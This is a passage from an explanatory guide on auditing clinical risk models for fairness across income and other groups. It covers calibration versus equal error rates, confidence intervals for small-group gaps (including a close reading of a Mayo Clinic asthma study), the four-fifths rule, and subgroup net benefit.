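Lower-income children make up 67% of the asthma clinic's children with an attack and 47% of those without, a difference of 0.196 before rounding. The repaired model's mean squared error (its Brier score) is 0.1125, so the total is 0.1125 × 0.196, or about 0.022. All of it is imbalance, because the model is calibrated within each group. Halving the error would halve the total, but changing the model without making it more accurate can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. A low total doesn't prove that a model is fair, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

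### How the spread of risk affects error rates

Error rates can also differ between groups with the same prevalence. Suppose a third group of 1,000 children has the same prevalence as the higher-income group (10%), but every child has a risk of exactly 10%. A calibrated model with a threshold of 15% would flag none of them. Its sensitivity would be zero, compared with 60% in the higher-income group, even though the clinic would be applying the same rule to both groups and using correct estimates.

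Sensitivity and the false positive rate count all the children on either side of the threshold, including those far from it. Whether the clinic holds groups to the same standard depends on the children close to the threshold, for whom a small shift in it would change the decision. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this mismatch the problem of infra-marginality and illustrates it with the data behind the COMPAS dispute. A model of rearrest for violent offences ranked Black and White defendants about equally well (AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.75). Its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants, who were also rearrested for such offences more often (21%, compared with 12% of White defendants). The researchers then made the predictions for Black defendants steadily worse by averaging the estimates of low-risk and high-risk people. The false positive rates became equal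 when the AUROC for Black defendants fell to 0.57, little better than chance.

With a calibrated model and one threshold for both groups, the group with higher prevalence usually has the higher false positive rate. Long states this as a general rule, but there are exceptions. If the clinic could identify every future attack in the lower-income group with certainty, that group's false positive rate would be zero despite its higher prevalence.

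### The case for putting calibration first

Those who put calibration first base their argument on the harms and benefits behind the threshold. A review is worth offering if the child's risk of an attack, multiplied by the benefit of a needed review, is at least as large as the chance of no attack multiplied by the harm of an unneeded one. The threshold is therefore harm ÷ (harm + benefit). By choosing 15%, the clinic judged that a needed review does about 5.7 times as much good as an unneeded one does harm. Raising the higher-income group's sensitivity to 90% would add 19 unneeded reviews for each needed one, far more than the 5.7 the clinic judged worthwhile.

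Long argues that a fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of everyone who might suffer from a wrong decision, and that it does so through the threshold. When prevalence differs between income groups, equal false positive rates usually require different thresholds, so the clinic would treat two children with the same risk differently because of their parents' income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* summarises the philosopher Hedden's argument that an estimate must have the same evidential meaning in every group. Calibration also matters in practice, because if an estimate of 15% meant an actual risk of 15% in one group and 25% in another, doctors who noticed would start adjusting the estimates by income in their heads.

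Forcing error rates to be equal can also leave both groups worse off. In the COMPAS data, if a threshold of 25% is best for everyone, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to set the threshold at 17% for one group and 31% for the other, so neither group gets the threshold that is best for it.

The main weakness of this position is that a bad model can easily be calibrated. A developer could use only income, giving every lower-income child an estimate of 20% and every higher-income child 10%. Both estimates match the observed rates. At a threshold of 15%, the clinic would review all the lower-income children and none of the higher-income ones, and miss 100 attacks. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* compares this kind of model to redlining, in which banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods regardless of the applicant. An auditor who relies on calibration must therefore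 also check that the model uses the available information equally well in each group.

Calibration also depends on which groups the auditor compares. The philosopher Hu points out that a model calibrated for one pair of groups will be miscalibrated for some other division of the same people unless it is perfectly accurate. Label bias is a more serious problem, because a model can be calibrated to a recorded outcome that understates poorer children's needs. A single threshold is right only if errors do equal harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long accepts different thresholds when errors do unequal harm. For example, a missed attack may well be more dangerous for a child who lives an hour from a hospital.

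### The case for putting error rates first

The opposing view focuses on the children harmed by the model's errors. A child who is going to have an attack needs the review, and a calibrated estimate does little for the family if the model misses the child. On this view, children with the same need should have the same chance of getting help, whatever their group. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about false alarms, arguing that people who do not have the outcome have done nothing to deserve higher scores than their counterparts in another group.

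Some philosophers also raise concerns about injustice. Grant observes that disadvantaged people have fewer of the characteristics that predict good outcomes, so those who are low-risk have trouble showing it. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. They are especially concerned when the lower accuracy results from past injustice. Prevalence can also have unjust causes. If damp housing gives poorer children more attacks, treating their higher risk as a neutral fact in a model may seem like accepting the housing conditions.

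But the attacks are real whatever caused them, and a child in a damp flat has a stronger claim to a review. In the repaired example, the clinic could equalise both error rates only by refusing reviews to 115 lower-income children with a 30% risk, and this would not fix the damp. Equalising error rates does not solve label bias either, because auditors calculate the rates from the same records. Chouldechova acknowledges this problem in the COMPAS data, which count people who reoffended without being caught as not having reoffended.

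An unequal error rate is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of unfairness. The legal scholar Hellman takes this view of the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A difference in the ratio might mean that a decision-maker cares less about one kind of error when it affects one group, but it can also arise from a difference in prevalence between groups. The repaired model, for example, has correct estimates and uses a single threshold, yet it makes 3.5 false positives for each false negative in the higher-income group and 21 in the lower-income group.

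These objections do not defeat Lazar and Stone's argument, because it does not depend on equality between groups. On their view, the model with incomplete records would be objectionable even if its sensitivity had been just as low in the other group, because it caught only half the attacks it could have caught in lower-income children.

### Accepting small gaps

Both theorems concern exact or nearly exact equality, which few clinics need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations that are possible if groups may differ slightly in false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV. They used steps of one percentage point and a wide range of prevalences. When no difference was allowed, there were 3,640 combinations, all with equal prevalence. When differences of up to 10 points were allowed, there were 199,314. With a limit of five points, many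 combinations remained even when prevalence differed by up to 20 points. More combinations were possible when the prevalences were 40% and 50% than when they were 10% and 20%, as in the asthma clinic.

They then looked for solutions in real data. In a set of Portuguese school records, the prevalence of the predicted outcome ranged from 17% to 26% depending on parents' education, and a solution existed as long as the model flagged between 5% and 55% of students. One outcome of a Ukrainian language exam had a prevalence of 4% among female students and 11% among male students, and no solution existed for it, however many students the model flagged.

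These results show what is possible in principle, because the researchers chose whom to flag using the true outcomes, which a real model does not know. The equation above gives a stricter estimate of what the asthma clinic could achieve. If 30% of flags are correct in the higher-income group, all three measures can stay within five points of each other only if that group's sensitivity is about 36% or less, which means missing nearly two-thirds of its attacks or more.

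When an outcome is rare, a tolerance in percentage points can be too easy to meet. Suppose sepsis occurred in 0.3% of one group's visits and 0.6% of another's, and a model had a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 19.3% in both. The PPVs would be 1.4% and 2.7%, well within a five-point tolerance, even though a flag would be about twice as likely to be right in the second group.

According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), no finite list of tests can certify that a model is fair, because the groups can always differ in some respect that the list does not cover. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) accept that a model often cannot perform identically for all groups, and would let hospitals use an unequal one if the hospitals know where it is weaker. They add that disclosure must lead to work on the weaker results and not excuse them. A tolerance for differences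 between groups is most defensible if clinicians and families set it in advance, based on the harm each error does.

### Matching the criterion to the decision

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, suggest choosing between calibration and equal error rates by asking whether the patient would always prefer a higher or a lower estimate. With an invasive test, such as the catheter sample that UTICalc recommends, the patient usually has no such preference, because errors in both directions do harm. Calibration should therefore come first, with one threshold for everyone. The auditor should look most closely at estimates near UTICalc's 2% threshold, where a small error changes the decision. If infections are more common among poorer babies, a larger share of those without an infection may get a catheter, but this alone is no reason to change the threshold. Neher and Wolfson (2026),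 in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, also tie the choice of metric to the clinical use, and they focus on calibration.

When a screening flag leads only to something cheap and harmless, such as a nurse's phone call, missing a child matters much more than a false alarm. Approximate parity, in the form of a minimum sensitivity for every group, suits this case. If the clinic sets a common threshold low enough for every group to reach 95% sensitivity, the groups' sensitivities cannot differ by more than five percentage points, and no group has to lose accuracy to close the gap. False positive rates will still differ, which is acceptable while calls are cheap.

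Screening for child abuse is different because families always prefer a lower score, so the false positive rate in each group matters most.

Rationed help is the strongest case for putting sensitivity first. Patients would all prefer a high score, and the number of places sets the threshold, so the argument from harms and benefits no longer picks out one correct value. Suppose the asthma clinic has 400 places for the 800 children with a 30% risk. Whichever 400 it chooses, about 120 of them will have an attack:

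| How the clinic fills 400 places | Places (higher-, lower-income) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 100, 300 | 30%, 45% |
| To equalise sensitivity | 133, 267 | 40%, 40% |
| Lower-income children first | 0, 400 | 0%, 60% |

Here, requiring equal sensitivity doesn't reduce the number of attacks reached, but it gives lower-income children 33 fewer places than a lottery would. For a programme meant to reduce inequality, a better requirement is that sensitivity be at least as high in the poorer group as in the better-off group. The estimates still have to be calibrated, or the clinic will include the wrong children among the 800 it selects.

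Real estimates vary more finely, so favouring one group usually reduces the total benefit, though perhaps only slightly. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) modelled lung cancer screening for 480,488 UK adults, with enough scans for only 3% of them. Among the efficient ways of dividing the scans between the most deprived fifth and everyone else, the benefit varied by 4.2 units per 10,000 people for the most deprived fifth but by only 0.8 for the whole population.

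## Telling a real gap from chance in small groups

An audit covers only some of the children a model will assess, and next year's children would give somewhat different results. In a small group, a single missed child can shift the sensitivity by several percentage points, so the auditor has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### The Mayo Clinic asthma study

One of the first audits of a children's risk model by socioeconomic status had this problem. In 2022 Juhn and colleagues at Mayo Clinic examined two models that estimated whether a child with persistent asthma would have an attack in the next year. Both were part of a system that summarised records for clinicians at a primary care practice in Olmsted County, Minnesota. The first model used naïve Bayes, a simple probability method, with five inputs: earlier attacks, symptoms, hospital visits for asthma, and two types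 of medication. The second was built from decision trees and used more inputs, including race and family status.

The developers trained the models on 133 children and tested them on 113 others. Juhn and colleagues measured socioeconomic status with the HOUSES index, which is based on property records, and compared children in the lowest quarter with those in the other three. Their main measure was the balanced error rate, the mean of the false positive rate and the false negative rate (100% minus sensitivity). A lower rate is better, and 50% is no better than chance. For example, a model that flagged 30% of children at random would have a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 70%, which average 50%.

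| | Lowest quarter | Other quarters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model: sensitivity | 38% | 59% | 0.64 |
| First model: false positive rate | 43% | 37% | 1.17 |
| First model: balanced error rate | 0.53 | 0.39 | 1.35 |
| Second model: sensitivity | 50% | 76% | 0.66 |
| Second model: false positive rate | 57% | 62% | 0.92 |
| Second model: balanced error rate | 0.54 | 0.43 | 1.25 |

Both models did worse for the poorest children, mainly because they missed more asthma attacks. Juhn and colleagues suggested incomplete records as a possible reason. In the training group, asthma severity was missing for 41% of children in the lowest socioeconomic quarter and 24% of the rest.

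The balanced error rate, like other combined scores, can hide a gap in missed attacks. The invented clinic's first model missed 30% of attacks in one group and 20% in the other, but its balanced error rate was 0.225 in the lower-income group and 0.20 in the higher-income group, a ratio of only 1.13.

### How much of the result holds up

The lowest quarter contained 15 test children, of whom eight had an attack. The first model caught three of the eight, compared with 17 of 29 in the other quarters. The gap in sensitivity is 21 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for a difference between two proportions is

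difference ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂],

where *p* is the sensitivity in each group and *n* the number of children who had an attack. Here it runs from −17 to +59 points. The data are compatible with a model that catches far fewer attacks in poorer children, and also with one that catches somewhat more. If the true sensitivities were equal, chance would produce a result at least this uneven about 43% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers).

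The ratio of 1.35 is just as fragile. If the first model had caught one more of the eight attacks, the ratio would have been 1.19. A rough interval around 1.35 runs from 0.8 to 2.3. The second model doesn't provide independent confirmation, because Juhn and colleagues tested it on the same children.

Juhn and colleagues also tried the Area Deprivation Index. Only six test children lived in the most deprived quarter of areas by its national ranking, and none had an attack, so they could not calculate sensitivity for that group. They took this as a sign that the index misclassifies families. That may be true, but 35% of all the test children had an attack, and at that rate there is about a 7% chance that none of six children would have one.

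The paper also overstates the disparity by socioeconomic status relative to disparities by other characteristics. Its text gives the second model's ratio for race as 1.04, but its table gives 1.48, which matches the error rates printed beside it. The ratios for age (1.36 and 1.57) were higher than those for status in both models, and the first model's ratio for sex (1.75) was also higher. For sensitivity alone, the gap by status was larger than the gaps by age, sex and race in both models, though the same small numbers make that ranking unreliable.

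The evidence for a gap in record completeness is stronger. All seven items the researchers checked, such as smoking exposure and missed school, were missing more often in the lowest quarter, in both the training and the test group. In the two groups combined, severity was missing for 17 of 37 children in the lowest quarter (46%) and 47 of 194 in the rest (24%). The interval for that difference runs from 5 to 39 percentage points. But none of the seven items was an input to the first model, so their absence cannot have caused its errors directly. At most, it suggests that these children's records were less complete overall.

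Juhn and colleagues called their findings preliminary and asked for larger studies, but others have been less careful. Mayo Clinic News Network described the gap in performance as "a significant difference", although Juhn and colleagues reported no test or interval for it. Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, repeats the ratio of 1.35 without an interval, describes the 41% with no recorded severity as having "missing EHR records", and concludes that gaps in the data drive the bias.

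### Better intervals

The rough formula is unreliable in the smallest groups. If a model caught all eight of eight attacks, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the result were certain. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method finds every true sensitivity that could plausibly have produced the observed count. It gives 63% to 100% for eight of eight, and 9% to 76% for the three of eight in the Mayo study. Exact intervals are slightly wider than they need to be. Wilson's method is a good default because its intervals are narrower, such as 14% to 69% for three of eight.

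To assess a gap, an auditor needs a confidence interval for the difference, because comparing the two groups' intervals by eye can mislead. Suppose sensitivity is 60% in one group and 74% in another, each with a margin of 8 points. The two intervals overlap, but the difference is 14 points with a margin of about 11, so its interval excludes zero. Newcombe's method builds an interval for the difference from the two groups' Wilson intervals. For the Mayo study, it gives −15 to +50 points. In the invented clinic, the first model caught 80 of 100 attacks in one group and 140 of 200 in the other, which gives an interval of −1 to +19 points. This includes zero, so even with 1,000 children in each group, the clinic cannot quite rule out chance as the explanation for the 10-point gap.

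AUROC, calibration slopes and ratios of error rates have no such simple formula, and for these auditors generally use the bootstrap:

1. Draw a random sample of children from each group, with replacement, keeping each group at its original size. Some children will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the measure in each group, and the difference between them.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
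4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as the 95% interval.

The bootstrap resamples only the children in the data. If a model caught eight of eight attacks, it will catch every attack in every resample, and the interval will again be 100% to 100%. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used Wilson intervals for sensitivity and the bootstrap for AUROC on 22,281 chest X-rays. They also compared each group with everyone outside it.

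An interval that includes zero doesn't prove there is no gap, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, say 5 points. If the whole interval lies above 5, the gap matters. If it lies entirely between −5 and +5, any gap is acceptably small. If it crosses either limit, as in the Mayo study and the invented clinic, the audit can't determine whether there is a gap that matters.

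### What later studies found

The closest study to a repeat of the Mayo study comes from the same hospital but concerns adults. In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained four types of algorithm to predict a dementia diagnosis within a year. In a research cohort of 3,041 people, all four had a higher balanced error rate in the lowest HOUSES quarter, but only by 4% to 18%, compared with 35% and 25% in the asthma study. The largest gaps in that cohort, about 34%, came from using the national Area Deprivation Index, which put just 129 people in the low-status group, roughly 39 of whom would have been in the test set.

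A second cohort of 19,572 people had no HOUSES scores. The error rate was 6% to 9% higher for people in deprived areas under the national deprivation ranking. Under the state ranking, it was 5% to 6% higher with three algorithms and 6% lower with the fourth. These gaps are much smaller than the asthma study suggested.

Liu and colleagues report nearly all these differences as statistically significant, but their tests look unsound because they appear to have treated the 1,000 bootstrap results for each group as independent observations. With the random forest algorithm, for example, the error rates by HOUSES were 0.318 and 0.294. Judging by the published intervals, this difference of 0.024 is about half its standard error, which is well within chance. Treating the resamples as independent would divide the standard error by √1,000 and make the same difference look like 17 standard errors.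 Based on the published intervals, none of the four gaps by HOUSES is distinguishable from zero.

Low-status men had higher error rates than other men, but low-status women had lower error rates than other women with all four algorithms. Mayo Clinic's *Discover the HOUSES Platform* (2026) nevertheless tells users that results across the sexes varied by algorithm except with HOUSES, which was "directionally correct" for all four.

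Other evidence on asthma is mixed. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes models for several lung diseases, developed with about 300 patients. The asthma model showed no significant difference by socioeconomic status, while the model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was more accurate for people of higher status. Makkad and colleagues earlier found racial disparities on three of four criteria in two scores that predict childhood asthma, but racial disparities don't establish socioeconomic ones. It is still unclear whether models that predict asthma attacks generally work less well for poorer children.

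### The 0.8 to 1.25 rule

Juhn and colleagues counted a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.25 as a meaningful difference, as did the Portuguese dental study. The rule comes from US employment law. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when an employer's selection rate for one group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hired 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio would be 0.7, which is below that limit. The upper limit, 1.25, is 1 ÷ 0.8 and covers the same gap when the ratio is inverted.

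*Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the rule as a screening test. Under the guidelines, a larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Researchers who borrow only the numerical threshold can easily overlook this caution.

The rule's legal future is uncertain. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the employment commission's reading of the law, including the guidelines, is unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has since sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review. The guidelines never set a standard for how many sick children a model may miss, so the legal uncertainty makes little difference to a hospital audit.

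The statistical objection is that the rule ignores the number of children. With groups as small as those in the Mayo study, a model that worked equally well for both groups would fall outside the band about half the time. Ahmed gives a possible example in which models predicting readmission among 112,077 patients who had bowel cancer surgery failed the test only for the "Other" racial category. That category made up less than 6% of patients and may have included people whose race was recorded wrongly.

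Passing a fairness test can be as uninformative as failing one. *A fair machine learning model to predict flares of systemic lupus erythematosus* reports ratios of false negative rates from 0.80 to 1.24 and treats all of them as fair. The ratio of 1.24 means the model missed flares 24% more often in Hispanic patients than in White patients. Without a confidence interval, readers cannot tell whether the true ratio falls within the range the paper counts as fair.

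*Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* handles the rule better. It reports a ratio of sensitivities between Black and White patients of 0.96, with an interval of 0.95 to 0.98, so a reader can see that the gap is small and unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers call the choice of limits arbitrary and also tried a stricter band of 0.90 to 1.11, which a few comparisons fell outside.

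### How many children an audit needs

The margin of error for sensitivity depends far more on the number of children with the outcome than on the size of the group. Bissoto and colleagues had 1,696 X-rays from patients with a collapsed lung and 1,164 from Black patients. The margin was 25 points for the larger, collapsed-lung group and 6 points for Black patients, presumably because few of the collapsed-lung X-rays also showed the enlarged heart that the model was meant to detect.

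To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, an auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

children with the outcome. For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of 10 points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.01, or about 62. If 2% of children have the outcome, the group must contain about 3,100 children. Comparing groups takes more, because both estimates are uncertain. The table shows the numbers needed in each group, including at the 0.37% prevalence of sepsis in the emergency department study:

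| Aim | Children with the outcome | Group size at 10% | At 2% | At 0.37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to within 10 points | 62 | 620 | 3,100 | 16,800 |
| Sensitivity to within 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 12,300 | 66,500 |
| Difference to within 10 points | 123 | 1,230 | 6,150 | 33,200 |
| 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% | 294 | 2,940 | 14,700 | 79,500 |

These numbers are for one group, so if that group is the poorest quarter of patients, a hospital needs four times as many children in total, or 12,400 for the least demanding aim at 2% prevalence. Estimating a false positive rate takes far fewer children, because most children do not have the outcome. With the same 3,100 children, a hospital could estimate a false positive rate near 20% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

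### Repeat visits and repeated tests

All these calculations assume that each outcome comes from a different child. But one child with severe asthma may come to hospital six times in a year, and a model that misses the first attack will probably miss the others for the same reason, so an auditor learns little more from the six misses than from one.

Statisticians allow for repeat visits by the same child with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of visits per child and *r* is the correlation between results for the same child. If 31 children had two attacks each and *r* was 0.5, the design effect would be 1.5. The 62 attacks would give as much information as about 41 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 10 points to 12. If poorer children return to the emergency department more often, their results are less certain than the number of visits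 suggests. The auditor can pick one visit per child at random, or bootstrap by drawing children instead of visits, keeping each child's visits together.

A very narrow interval is a reason to check whether researchers counted repeated events in the same patient as independent. *Evaluating precision medicine tools in cystic fibrosis for racial and ethnic fairness* reports that a model that predicts lung flare-ups over three months had a sensitivity of 59.6% for Black patients (58.2% to 60.8%) and 62.7% for White patients (62.5% to 63.0%). A study the size of Mayo's could not detect a 3-point gap. An interval as narrow as the one for White patients normally requires at least 100,000 flare-ups, but only about 40,000 people in the US have cystic fibrosis, so many of the flare-ups must come from the same people. If the researchers counted them as independent, the true intervals are wider.

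Testing many groups and measures can also produce significant differences by chance. The Mayo paper gives 56 ratios, covering six characteristics, five measures and two models. If the researchers had tested each ratio at the usual 5% level, they could have expected about three significant results even if both models worked equally well for everyone.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with five tests a p-value has to be 0.01 or less. It guards well against false alarms but can miss real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/5, the second with 0.05 × 2/5, and so on. The largest p-value that meets its limit counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones. With p-values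 of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while the first three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because 0.021 is below its limit of 0.03.

In a safety audit, where missing a real gap may harm children, the less strict procedure is usually better. If the auditor has chosen the main comparison in advance, the other comparisons can serve as leads to follow up. Neither correction helps if the p-values are wrong, as they probably were when Liu and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg.

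### Combining years, hospitals and small groups

A hospital with too few cases can add data from earlier years. The Mayo team would have needed about eight test groups like theirs to reach 62 attacks in the lowest quarter. The years are comparable only if the model, the care and the way staff record the outcome stayed much the same. The added data also need to exclude children whose records were used to train the model, because a model usually performs better on its training data.

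Adding hospitals is faster, but simply combining their counts can create a gap that no hospital has. Suppose a model catches 90% of attacks at one hospital and 60% at another, in both income groups:

| | Higher-income | Lower-income |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Second hospital | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Combined | 84 of 100 (84%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |

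The auditor should calculate the gap within each hospital and then average the gaps, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Here the average is zero, but the combined gap of 18 points still matters to families because lower-income children mostly attend the hospital where the model works badly. The remedy is to find out what is wrong at that hospital.

Even several hospitals combined may have too few children to audit intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes, such as Hispanic girls. Four income bands, five ethnic groups and two sexes make 40 groups. At 2% prevalence, an audit would need 124,000 children to have 62 cases in each group, and more in practice because the groups are never equal in size.

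Partial pooling makes better use of small groups by combining each group's own result with the average for all groups. The weight on the group's own result is

*t*² ÷ (*t*² + *s*²),

where *t* is how much true sensitivity typically varies between groups (as a standard deviation) and *s* is the standard error of the group's result. Suppose the average sensitivity is 80%, *t* is 10 points, and the model caught four of eight attacks in one group. With eight cases *s* is about 14 points, so the group's own 50% gets a weight of one-third and the pooled estimate is 70%. If the model had caught 100 of 200 attacks, the weight would be 93% and the estimate 52%.

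In practice, auditors fit a multilevel regression, which estimates *t* from the data. It can also pull each group's estimate towards the value expected from the group's separate attributes rather than towards the overall average. For low-income Hispanic girls, that value comes from the results for all low-income children, all Hispanic children and all girls.

Partial pooling pulls each group's estimate towards those of the other groups, and it pulls the smallest groups most strongly. This reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a real failure. Suppose a model catches four of the eight attacks in one group, and pooling raises the estimated detection rate to 70%. If the true rate in that group is 50%, the pooled estimate is too high. An auditor should therefore publish the raw count beside the pooled estimate and its interval, and read the records of the four children whose attacks the model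 missed.

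## Comparing the clinical benefit each group receives

Calibration and error rates show where a model goes wrong, but not how much children benefit from its flags. Net benefit measures this by putting needed and unneeded interventions on one scale. Each true positive adds one, each false positive subtracts a fraction of one, and the total is divided by the number of children assessed.

### How the threshold sets the exchange rate

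The fraction comes from the risk threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unneeded biopsy. At the asthma clinic's threshold of 15%, the odds are 15 to 85, so an unneeded review counts as 0.176 of a needed one.

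To derive the formula, let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the values of a true positive, a false positive, a false negative and a true negative.

1. At the threshold *t*, a review and no review are equally good, so *t*(*a* − *c*) = (1 − *t*)(*d* − *b*). The odds *t*/(1 − *t*) therefore equal (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *c*), the harm of an unneeded review divided by the benefit of a needed one.
2. The average value per child is (*a*TP + *b*FP + *c*FN + *d*TN)/*N*, where TP, FP, FN and TN are the four counts and *N* is the number of children.
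3. False negatives are all the attacks minus the true positives, and true negatives are all the children without an attack minus the false positives. With prevalence *p*, the average value becomes *d* − (*d* − *c*)*p* + (*a* − *c*) × [TP − *t*/(1 − *t*) × FP]/*N*.
4. The terms *d* and (*d* − *c*)*p* are the same whichever model the clinic uses, so they cannot affect the choice between models. Dropping them and counting in units of (*a* − *c*) leaves

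net benefit = [TP − *t*/(1 − *t*) × FP] ÷ *N*.

In the higher-income group, the clinic's second model produces 60 true positives and 140 false positives per 1,000 children, so its net benefit is 60 − 0.176 × 140, or about 35 net true positives per 1,000. In the lower-income group, the net benefit is 90 − 0.176 × 210, or about 53. With complete records, it would be 180 − 0.176 × 420, or about 106. The model therefore has a greater net benefit in the lower-income group, but missing records halve the benefit those children could receive.

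### Comparing the model with a review for everyone

A model is useful only if it does better than the simple alternatives of reviewing nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and reviewing everybody. Clinicians also disagree about thresholds, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of them, in a graph called a decision curve. The table does the same for three thresholds, in net true positives per 1,000 children:

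| | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income: model | 44 | 35 | 25 |
| Higher-income: review everyone | 0 | −59 | −125 |
| Lower-income: model, actual records | 67 | 53 | 38 |
| Lower-income: model, complete records | 133 | 106 | 75 |
| Lower-income: review everyone | 111 | 59 | 0 |

At the 15% threshold, the model is clearly worth using for higher-income children. For lower-income children, the clinic would do slightly better to ignore the model and review them all (a net benefit of 59 against 53), because those the model does not flag have an average risk of 15.7%, just above the threshold. The clinic would miss this problem if it pooled both groups, since the model would then have a net benefit of 44 and reviewing everyone would have a net benefit of zero.

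The difference between 53 and 59 could easily be due to chance, since its rough 95% interval runs from 28 in favour of reviewing everyone to 16 in favour of the model. Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance should not decide the choice, because someone who has to choose should pick the option with the best expected result. They accept that an interval helps to show whether more research is needed. That is often the more pressing question in an audit, because the clinic can still collect better records.

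The choice of threshold affects this comparison more than chance does. At 10%, reviewing every lower-income child is far better than using the model on its actual records, and at 20% it is far worse. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* explains that nobody can calculate the right threshold from predictions and outcomes alone, because it depends on harms and benefits. Clinicians should therefore agree on a reasonable range before they see the decision curve. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* warns researchers against finding the thresholds where their model does best and then recommending those.

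When doctors would otherwise treat everyone, the benefit is easier to express as interventions avoided. At the error rates given earlier, UTICalc's first version spares about 325 in every 1,000 feverish children an unneeded catheter but misses 3.5 infections. At its 2% threshold, one missed infection counts as much as 49 unneeded catheters, so the misses offset about 171 of the catheters spared. This is equivalent to avoiding 154 catheters per 1,000 children without missing any infection. An auditor could calculate this figure separately for each income group.

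### Why ordinary net benefit misleads between groups

Net benefit was designed to compare models in the same patients. It is much less suitable for comparing groups, because its maximum is the prevalence of the outcome, which can differ between groups. A perfect asthma model would have a net benefit of 200 per 1,000 in the lower-income group and 100 per 1,000 in the higher-income group. The actual model achieves 26% of the maximum for lower-income children and 35% for higher-income children, even though its raw net benefit is higher for lower-income children.

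The zero point is also misleading. If the clinic reviewed nobody, both groups would have a net benefit of zero, although twice as many lower-income children would have an attack. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues trace this to the fourth step of the derivation. The term (*d* − *c*)*p* is the same for every model but differs between groups, so a comparison between groups must include it.

Their alternative, subgroup net benefit, restores the term and changes the scale. A child who has no attack and no review counts as 1, and a child who has an attack without a review counts as 0. The formula is then

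subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit,

where λ = (*a* − *c*)/(*d* − *c*) is the effectiveness of treatment. If λ is 1, treatment makes a child with the outcome as well off as one who was never going to have it, and if λ is 0, treatment is useless. For a preventive programme, they suggest using the relative risk reduction, the share of expected cases that the programme prevents.

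Suppose a specialist review prevents half of attacks, so λ is 0.5:

| | Higher-income | Lower-income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Model, actual records | 0.918 | 0.826 | 0.091 |
| Model, complete lower-income records | 0.918 | 0.853 | 0.065 |
| Review everyone | 0.871 | 0.829 | 0.041 |

The model narrows the gap a little even with missing records. Completing the records would about double the gain for lower-income children, from 26 to 53 units per 1,000 children. One unit is worth as much as sparing one child an untreated attack.

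The last row shows why a policy should not be judged by the gap alone. Reviewing everyone produces the smallest gap, but mainly because it leaves higher-income children worse off than if the clinic offered no reviews. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore recommend raising the figure for the group with the lowest one. If there are enough places, this does not conflict with helping the whole population. The overall figure is the average of the groups' figures, weighted by size, so improving one group's figure without affecting the others also improves the overall figure.

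### Two tests in UK Biobank

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on two models built from UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. All the patients were aged 40 to 70, so the figures illustrate the method but are not evidence about children.

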